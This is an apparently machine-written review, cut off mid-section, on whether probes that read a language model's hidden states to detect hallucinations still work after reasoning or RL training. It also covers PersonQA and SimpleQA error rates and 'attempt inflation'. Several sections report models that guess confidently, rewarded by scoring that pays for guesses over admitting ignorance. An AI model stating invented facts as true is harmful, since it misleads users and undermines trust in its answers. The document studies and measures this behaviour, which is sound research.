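# Applying hallucination probes to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning

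## What hallucination probes are and how reasoning models differ from the models they were built on

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model is stating something false, or whether it can answer a question at all. Hallucination here means a false or invented claim that a model states as fact; some researchers prefer the word confabulation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and it can flag a possible error that the wording doesn't reveal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that a small model gave some wrong answers with an average probability of about 0.95 per word.

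Researchers built most of these probes on models that answer immediately. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long thinking trace before the answer and often learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Some of them invent more facts than their predecessors on tests such as PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. A probe from an older model would be an easy way to check for invented facts if it still worked on the reasoning model built from that older model. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a fixed truthfulness probe on questions about people after its original model was further trained by reinforcement learning, so there is only partial evidence on whether such probes still work.

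### From hidden state to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Kazei's main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of a prompt is therefore the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole question, and the model has not yet begun its answer at that point.

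Training a linear probe takes four steps. A researcher collects examples and labels them, for instance by asking the model several thousand trivia questions and grading the answers against a key. For each example she records the hidden state h at one layer and one token. She then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for true answers and low for false ones. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, so w picks out a direction in the space of hidden states and the score measures how far along it a given state lies. Last, she picks a cutoff, often zero, and treats any score below it as a warning.

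The usual way to fit w and b is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. A penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training set, which is a real danger when every example comes with thousands of numbers.

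A simpler variant needs no optimisation at all. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states of correctly answered questions (μ_true) and those of incorrectly answered ones (μ_false), and took the difference as the direction:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ_true + μ_false) / 2

The score is zero halfway between the two averages, so zero is a natural cutoff. The team repeated the calculation at many layers and kept the layer that best separated the two groups, typically one between the middle and the end of the network. Just 160 examples gave a robust probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

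Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions, as a toy example shows. Suppose a hidden state held only two numbers. Three true answers give the states (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5), and three false answers give (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so the difference in means is w = (3, 1) and the midpoint is (3.5, 2.5). Without the division by ‖w‖, which doesn't affect the ranking, the true answers score −3, 5 and 13 and the false ones −13, −5 and 3. With the cutoff at zero, the probe wrongly flags one true answer and misses one false answer. The direction (1, −1) separates the groups completely: subtracting the second number from the first, then subtracting 1, gives every true answer a score of 1 and every false answer −1. Logistic regression moves towards this direction because, unlike the difference in means, it accounts for the spread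 of both groups along the same diagonal.

To compare probes without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The toy data contain nine pairs of one true and one false answer. The difference in means ranks eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the direction (1, −1) ranks all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

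The two toy directions lie 63 degrees apart. By coincidence, Kazei measured the same angle in Qwen3-1.7B between the difference in means and the logistic-regression direction, for a probe that tells refusals from wrong answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two methods across three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets. The difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.834, and regularised logistic regression reached 0.952. Removing the difference-in-means direction from the data reduced detection to 0.499, which is chance. Detection therefore depends on that direction, but the direction alone misses part of the signal. These results also imply that a model has no single "truth direction" for later training to preserve or destroy, because the direction found depends partly on how the researcher fitted the probe.

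### Truthfulness and the limits of knowledge

A probe's training labels determine what it measures. A truthfulness probe is trained on statements labelled true or false, or answers labelled right or wrong, and it reads a hidden state after the claim is complete. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simple statements of this kind, such as ones that place a city in a country. A knowledge-boundary probe is trained to predict whether the model can answer a question correctly, and it usually reads only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on trivia and tested it on questions about the birth years of notable people, where it beat the best method without access to hidden states by 10 to 22 AUROC points on a 100-point scale.

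A knowledge-boundary probe and a truthfulness probe can disagree about an obscure person while both are right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Brenda Johnston, about whom a model has no stored facts. Asked for her city of birth, the model may write "Portland". A knowledge-boundary probe should score the question low, since the model has nothing to recall. If she really was born in Portland, the guess is true, and a truthfulness probe should score it high. If the model instead replies that it does not know her, the question is still beyond its knowledge, but the reply contains no false claim to warn about. Lucky guesses also cause errors in training labels, because a grader who checks only one answer per question will label the question as one the model knows.

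For well-known people the disagreement is reversed. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but much of what a model has learned about Obama ties him to Chicago. Cheang and colleagues separated errors of this sort from blind guesses by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. On a Llama model, the detection methods they tested reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. The hidden states mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, and they looked much the same whether the recalled association led to a true answer or a false one.

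The type of error depends largely on how famous the subject is. Among the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94 percent of the Llama model's answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 34 and 14 percent. A probe called a truthfulness probe may therefore do well on obscure people just by detecting that the model has nothing to recall, and may miss many of the model's errors about famous people.

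### How accurate probes are

Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a classifier trained on a model's hidden states could distinguish true statements from false ones. The same year, Marks and Tegmark found that a single direction in the space of hidden states accounted for much of this separation, and they popularised computing it as the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements. Orgad and colleagues later found that such detectors transfer poorly from one dataset to another.

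That weakness persists in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, where Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on 10,000 trivia questions, with labels based on the model's own answers. On new questions from the same collection, the AUROC was 0.766, 0.762 and 0.755 for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the probes ranked about one in four pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when a probe was trained on two datasets and tested on a third. Lee and colleagues' figure of 0.952 comes from an easier setting, in which the model reads matched true and false texts written by someone else, so 0.76 is a more realistic guide to how well a probe can detect a model's own hallucinations.

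### Base, instruct, reasoning and distilled models

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruct model is a base model trained further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on human preferences between answers. Nearly all the probes described so far were built for one of these two kinds of model.

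A reasoning model learns to write a thinking trace before its answer. Developers typically teach this by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which uses tasks whose answers a program can grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents the plainest case. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave every attempt a reward r for a correct final answer and for the required format, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of its group:

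A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then made attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The tasks came from mathematics, coding and logic, and the reward graded neither the content of the thinking nor biographical claims such as where somebody was born. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through more stages of training, which alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and, in late steps, also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

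Probe researchers seldom work on R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. They more often use one of the small models that carry its name, which DeepSeek made by distillation, training existing Llama and Qwen models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. For these models the developers "apply only SFT and do not include an RL stage" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). A distilled model may well pick up habits that R1 learned through reinforcement learning, but its own weights changed through imitation. If a probe still works on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it still works after fine-tuning on long reasoning texts, which is at best indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

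It is easy to make the same mistake with Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four training stages, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one with 30 billion, instead learned from larger Qwen3 models, first by copying their outputs and then by matching their token probabilities on text the smaller models had written.

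| Model | Direct parent | Training after the parent | RL stage of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RLVR only | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning and RL in alternation | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Imitation of R1 samples | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Imitation of R1 samples | No |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of R1 samples | No |
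| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B-Base | Four stages, including reasoning RL | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | No |

Which model a reasoning model was built on matters as much as how it was trained. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, as was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a probe trained on the Instruct model fails on the R1 model, the cause could therefore be the training that produced either one. How the model is run also matters. Kazei ran Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking switched off, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exactly like the ordinary models in their study. Both studies involve models that can reason, but neither was designed to test how reinforcement learning or thinking affects a probe.

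Better models and checkpoints are now public. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model family that includes RL-Zero models, which were trained by applying RLVR directly to the Olmo 3 base model. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 16 checkpoints of the related Olmo-3-7B-Think: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, 13 from the course of RLVR and the final model. A researcher could fit a probe on the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning and track its scores across the later ones.

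### What counts as reading correctly

A frozen probe is one that a researcher fits on one model and applies unchanged to another. There are four standards for judging whether it "still works" on the second model, and a probe can meet some but not others.

At a minimum, a probe trained on the original model should still rank true answers above false ones when applied to the reasoning model, which AUROC measures. A stricter test is whether the original cutoff still separates true answers from false ones. This is the test that matters if the probe is used to trigger warnings. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports the two results separately for a probe that distinguishes derivable problems from underivable ones.

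Another standard compares the frozen probe with an own probe, which is trained from scratch on the new model and serves as a ceiling. A frozen probe that scores 0.68 has lost almost nothing if the own probe scores 0.70, but it misses most of the signal if the own probe scores 0.95. Du and colleagues made this comparison for instruct models. The last standard requires the probe to beat a classifier that uses only the text, since a question's wording often indicates how hard it is. Kazei found that, for predicting correct answers in Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved on the text alone by about 3 percentage points or less.

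A frozen probe can fail because of its direction, its cutoff, its labels or its reading position. The toy model illustrates the first two. Its good probe is score = first number − second number − 1, with a cutoff at zero. Suppose further training adds (2, 0) to every hidden state, so that true answers score 3 and false ones 1. The AUROC is still 1, but no false answer scores below zero, so the probe flags none of them. Moving the cutoff to 2 fixes this. Suppose instead that training rearranges the states so that true and false answers differ only along the diagonal (1, 1). The frozen probe then gives them all the same score, and its AUROC drops to 0.5. No cutoff can fix this because the direction is wrong, though a probe trained on the new states would still separate true from false answers perfectly.

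A knowledge-boundary probe learns to predict which questions its original model answers correctly. Those labels can become wrong for a reasoning model trained from the original, even if the activations stay the same. If the reasoning model can work out answers to some questions the original got wrong, the probe's low scores on those questions are now wrong, and a researcher who reuses the old labels will not notice.

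Reasoning models most visibly disrupt a probe's reading position. An instruct model starts its answer right after the last prompt token, whereas a reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, which can be long. On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. A probe at the end of the prompt reads a hidden state from before any of this thinking. At the end of the answer, the same probe reads a hidden state that can draw on thousands of tokens of drafts, doubts and corrections, which its training examples never contained.

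## How often reasoning models invent facts about people and other subjects

Much of the concern that reasoning models invent more facts than their predecessors comes from one small table in the system card, a kind of safety report, for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The table compares them with o1, an older reasoning model, on two tests: PersonQA and SimpleQA, which has about four thousand short factual questions on mixed subjects. On PersonQA, the hallucination rate was 0.16 for o1, 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for o4-mini.

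### What the PersonQA figures measure

The accuracy and hallucination rates in OpenAI's system card are probably shares of all questions, including those a model declined, although OpenAI described PersonQA and SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 1, because every attempted answer is either right or wrong. For o1 on PersonQA, they add up to 0.63. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's two rates add up to 0.99, which agrees with the 1 percent abstention rate OpenAI later reported.

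On this reading, adding the two rates gives the share of questions a model attempted, and dividing the hallucination rate by that sum gives the share of those attempts that were wrong.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
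| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 80% |

o3 made twice as many errors about people as o1, partly because it answered more often. It attempted 92 percent of the questions. If its error rate on those had been 25 percent, like o1's on the questions it attempted, its hallucination rate would have been about 23 percent. The extra attempts therefore account for about 7 of the 17 percentage points of increase, and o3's higher error rate per attempt accounts for the other 10.

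o3's higher error rate doesn't prove that it was less reliable than o1 on the questions both models attempted. o1 declined 37 percent of the questions, presumably the ones it knew least about, so o3's extra attempts probably fell on hard questions. Out of every hundred questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong. It could have matched o1 wherever o1 gave an answer and made all its additional errors on questions that o1 left blank, but the published totals don't show whether it did. They do show that o4-mini missed some questions that o1 answered correctly, because it got 11 fewer right per hundred despite attempting more. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is a smaller model with less knowledge of the world. OpenAI said only that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the cause needs more research.

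All three models in the table are also reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a newer reasoning model invented more facts than an older one, but it can't isolate the effect of learning to reason.

### Why guessing pays

A few months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offered a general explanation. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns in any text, but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can't work out one it has rarely or never seen. It could say that it doesn't know, but according to OpenAI, models often guess instead because most tests count only right answers. On such a test, guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while admitting ignorance has none.

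Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 0, every guess pays. If k is 1, a guess pays only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if k is 3, only when p exceeds 75 percent. OpenAI recommends penalties of this kind in the main tests that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would do little against hundreds that reward guessing.

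In its own SimpleQA results, the ranking of two models depends on the scoring. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. o4-mini is two points higher on accuracy, but with k = 1, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both are reasoning models, so a reasoning model need not have an error rate as high as o4-mini's.

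Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create the same incentive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was no higher for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer. Suppose that one of 16 attempts at a problem is a lucky guess and the other 15 are a mixture of wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, all in the right format. DeepSeek's group formula then gives the lucky guess an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so training discourages admissions of ignorance as much as wrong answers. This happens on mathematics and coding problems, however, and experiments are needed to show whether the habit of guessing spreads to factual questions.

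### Attempts go up, knowledge mostly does not

The pattern seems to extend beyond PersonQA. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions a model left unanswered before and after reasoning training. They also compared accuracy on the questions that all the models attempted, which the PersonQA table does not include. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the shared questions, they were right 17.4 and 17.1 percent of the time, respectively. The second model knew about as much as the first but had almost stopped declining to answer, which Tu and colleagues call attempt inflation.

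Even without reinforcement learning, distillation can make a model answer more questions without making it more accurate. The distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 76 questions unanswered and got 17.5 percent of the shared questions right. At 14 billion parameters, distillation cut the number of unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102, while accuracy on the shared questions fell from 12.5 to 10.5 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model also became more overconfident, with its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rising from 0.60 to 0.69.

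DeepSeek's large models behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy on questions both models attempted rose from 27.5 percent with V3 to 34.6 percent with R1, and the calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.32. But R1's accuracy on the questions that only it attempted was modest.

Attempt inflation may even increase the number of errors a hallucination probe can catch. Many of the additional errors should be guesses about subjects on which the model has little or no stored knowledge, and Cheang and colleagues found that detectors work best on blind guesses. But their models answered directly, and a guess made after a thousand tokens of deliberation may not be recognizable as a guess from the hidden states.

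### The training pipeline matters

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped reasoning models by training method. Some had received supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning texts followed by reinforcement learning, and others only one of the two. The team tested each model and a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier trivia collection, and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

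| Training | Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
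| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

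All four models with the combined training gained accuracy on both tests, while every model with only one kind of training lost accuracy on at least one test.

The finding that combined training helps is less well supported than the other half of this result. Only one of its four comparisons, GLM-4-Z1-32B, tests a reasoning model against the base model it was trained from, and the gains there are 0.6 and 2.7 points. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same model with thinking turned off and on, so it measures the effect of thinking rather than training. R1 was not trained from the version of DeepSeek-V3 tested; both were trained from the same base model.

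Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false answers from missing ones. Inventing a date of birth and looping without answering both count as failures, though only the invented date is a hallucination. Yao and colleagues report that models trained only with reinforcement learning more often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Some of MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA may therefore come from missing answers.

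Yao and colleagues also tried to read the models' uncertainty from their hidden states. They found that the models with only one kind of training had partly lost this information, while it had become easier to read in the models with combined training. If this pattern is general, the models where a hallucination probe is most needed also contain less of the information it uses.

### Questions that invite a false answer

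DeepSeek-R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 in both of these studies, but it did worse in a third. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models on three hallucination tests and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models. Only two pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, involve reinforcement learning. The other four compare an Instruct model with a distilled one.

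The choice of questions probably explains why R1 looks worse here. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test whether a model can recall a fact. Li and Ng's tests include TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and HaluEval, in which the model has to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. HaluEval's format leaves little room to decline, so attempt inflation can't explain a worse result on it. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to a wrong step in R1's reasoning. Because the sample excludes questions that only R1 answered correctly, it can't show how often R1's reasoning corrected V3's errors.

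They also argue mathematically that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages hallucination. The expected reward is then the probability p of a right answer, and in the basic form of the algorithm only right answers change the model. If p is 0.01, 99 attempts in 100 leave the model unchanged, and the updates vary by about ten times their average size, which makes training unstable. The model must also keep varying its answers to find the rare correct ones, which produces more false statements. Finally, training does not steer a model away from a wrong answer that it always gives. In DeepSeek's group formula, 16 equally wrong attempts all have a reward equal to the group's mean, so the formula doesn't make any of them less likely.

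The last point explains why training may leave a confident error in place, but not why practice on mathematics should create new errors about people. Li and Ng's remedy was to add a reward for each reasoning sentence that a reference text supported and a penalty for each one it contradicted. Small Qwen and Llama models trained this way hallucinated less and got better at mathematics. So the problem is a reward that ignores whether the reasoning is true, more than reinforcement learning itself.

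Invented subjects make a stricter test, because any details a model gives about them are false. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 of them, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real terms and names, and discarded any that occurred in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. The named entities include conferences, elections and battles but no people. The table gives the percentage of questions about invented entities that each model answered as if the entities were real.

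| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 5 | 56 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 4 | 38 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15 | 48 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 77 | 85 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more on such questions, but their comparison is loose. They didn't test R1-Distill-Qwen-32B against its base model, and the worst model in the table, Gemma 3, is not a reasoning model. Rates also differ widely within one model family. On "when" questions, the rate was 10 percent for Qwen3-14B and 33 percent for Qwen3-32B, which differ in both size and training.

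The contrast between the columns is more useful for studying probes. GPT-OSS-20B nearly always answered correctly when asked directly whether an invented entity existed, but it often supplied a date when asked when the entity took place or began. The model apparently had some information that it lacked the answer but didn't use it, and a probe on the hidden states might recover that information. The result may carry over to obscure people, because models that declined questions about invented things also tended to decline questions about rare real ones (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for common ones).

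### Thinking for longer

A developer can also change how long a trained model thinks, which has a separate effect from training. GPT-OSS-20B invented fewer facts when it thought longer (first two rows of the table). Those figures cover only responses that reached a final answer, and the model tended to run past its token limit at the medium and high settings.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, varied the thinking budget more systematically. They described simulated worlds to a model and asked questions whose answers a program could check, such as how many objects a room contained or which tiles a flood would cover next. In a grid of rooms and corridors, the budget barely changed the overall error rate. From no thinking to the highest settings tested, the rate stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 7.2 and 8.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

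Sonnet 4.6's total error rate stayed steady with a high thinking budget, but its errors about things it could directly observe fell from 2.8 to 1.0 percent, while its errors about the consequences of actions rose from 19.7 to 25.9 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that open-ended prediction gives a model more opportunities to make up plausible intermediate states.

Outside the grid, thinking helped a lot. GPT-5.5's error rate on chess positions fell from 48.3 to 0.3 percent. On questions about long records of computer commands, even a low thinking budget cut it from 13.6 to 5.1 percent. Some of these gains may come from unequal output limits, since models without thinking could write only 256 tokens. The exception was questions that the records couldn't answer, where GPT-5.5 handled 76.9 percent correctly at the medium thinking setting and 80.8 percent without thinking, a difference of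 only about four questions.

The prompt described all of these worlds, so the test measures reading and inference. A question about a person instead requires the model to recall something from training, and thinking can either help it retrieve the fact or lead it to abandon a right answer.

### Models released since 2025

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no PersonQA result, which makes the original comparison harder to repeat. It instead covers ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. However, this test may favour the new model because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*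 (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy object that the card doesn't give the number of test items.

The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to k = 1 in the formula above. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's PersonQA rates. Under this definition, the PersonQA rates would be about 30 percent for o1, 80 percent for o3 and 75 percent for o4-mini.

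Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026 the top score was 33, and in September GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with 44. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

Some of this comes from more knowledge and the rest from more restraint, and the balance varies widely between developers. In the April results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of questions correctly and had a net score of 20, so it got about 37 percent wrong and declined to answer almost none. On the October version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which implies 22 percent wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 70 percent.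 Gemini 4 Carbon combined broad knowledge with a low hallucination rate of 11 percent. That rate and its net score imply about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show broad knowledge, since the lowest in September, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny non-reasoning model.

On a multilingual test of facts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also often answered "Unsure" (55.2 percent of the time), and it was wrong 12.1 percent of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the model's system card.

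The leading models as a group therefore no longer fit the 2025 pattern, in which newer reasoning models invented more. None of these newer results isolates questions about people or compares a model with its own version from before reasoning training, so they can't show what that training did. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that training a model to imitate reasoning traces, or training it with reinforcement learning alone, often makes its factual answers less reliable, especially on questions that the original model would have declined or that assume something false. A fair test of a probe on such a model should count wrong and declined answers separately, and compare the model with the one it was directly trained from.

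## How post-training changes the direction a probe reads

When a model and a further-trained version of it process the same text, any difference in a frozen probe's scores must come from the weights. This comparison shows whether training has moved the direction the probe reads, without the further shifts that a long thinking trace causes. The best comparison for truth covers only instruct models. Most of the evidence on reasoning models concerns other properties, such as whether a request is harmful.

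### Truth probes carry over to instruct models

Du and colleagues fitted difference-in-means probes on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to two models derived from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other, Meta's Instruct model, was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained each probe on five sets of simple true and false statements and tested it on a sixth. Each prompt contained four labelled examples followed by the statement, and the probe read the last token, just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The table shows the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly.

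| Statements about | Fine-tuned model, own probe | Fine-tuned model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Mixed facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

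The frozen probe came within 4 points of the own probe in all twelve comparisons and beat it in eight. The own probe's score isn't a strict upper limit here, because both probes were tested on a topic missing from their training data. On the inventor statements, which are the closest to questions about people, the frozen probe beat the own probe for both descendants. Tests on Mistral models gave similar results.

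The direction also kept its effect on behaviour. Adding it to the hidden states pushed a model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and subtracting it did the reverse. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the effects of the base model's direction and the descendant's own direction never differed by more than 0.04. This result also raises the possibility that the direction partly represents the model's upcoming answer rather than a judgement of the statement, because the probe read a token at which the model was about to say "TRUE" or "FALSE". The test also doesn't cover claims that a model invents itself, since the researchers supplied every statement.

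Du and colleagues also copied hidden states from one model into another while the second model judged a statement. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but states from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. A frozen probe may therefore keep working but miss information found only in the new representations.

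By contrast, the refusal direction transferred poorly from the base model to the Instruct model. The Instruct model refused 98 percent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the hidden states cut this to 1 percent, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95 percent. Adding the base direction made the Instruct model refuse 8 percent of harmless requests, while adding its own made it refuse all of them. Developers train instruct models to refuse, but have little reason to change how a model represents which country a city is in. However, these figures measure how well a direction controls behaviour, and a probe may still be able to read a property along a direction that no longer controls the model.

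### Distillation rotates the direction but spares the ranking

Probes for harmful requests carry over to distilled reasoning models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes on four base models and applied the probes unchanged to the DeepSeek-R1 models distilled from those base models. The training data was XSTest, 450 prompts that pair unsafe requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes read hidden states averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos tested them on types of prompt absent from the training data.

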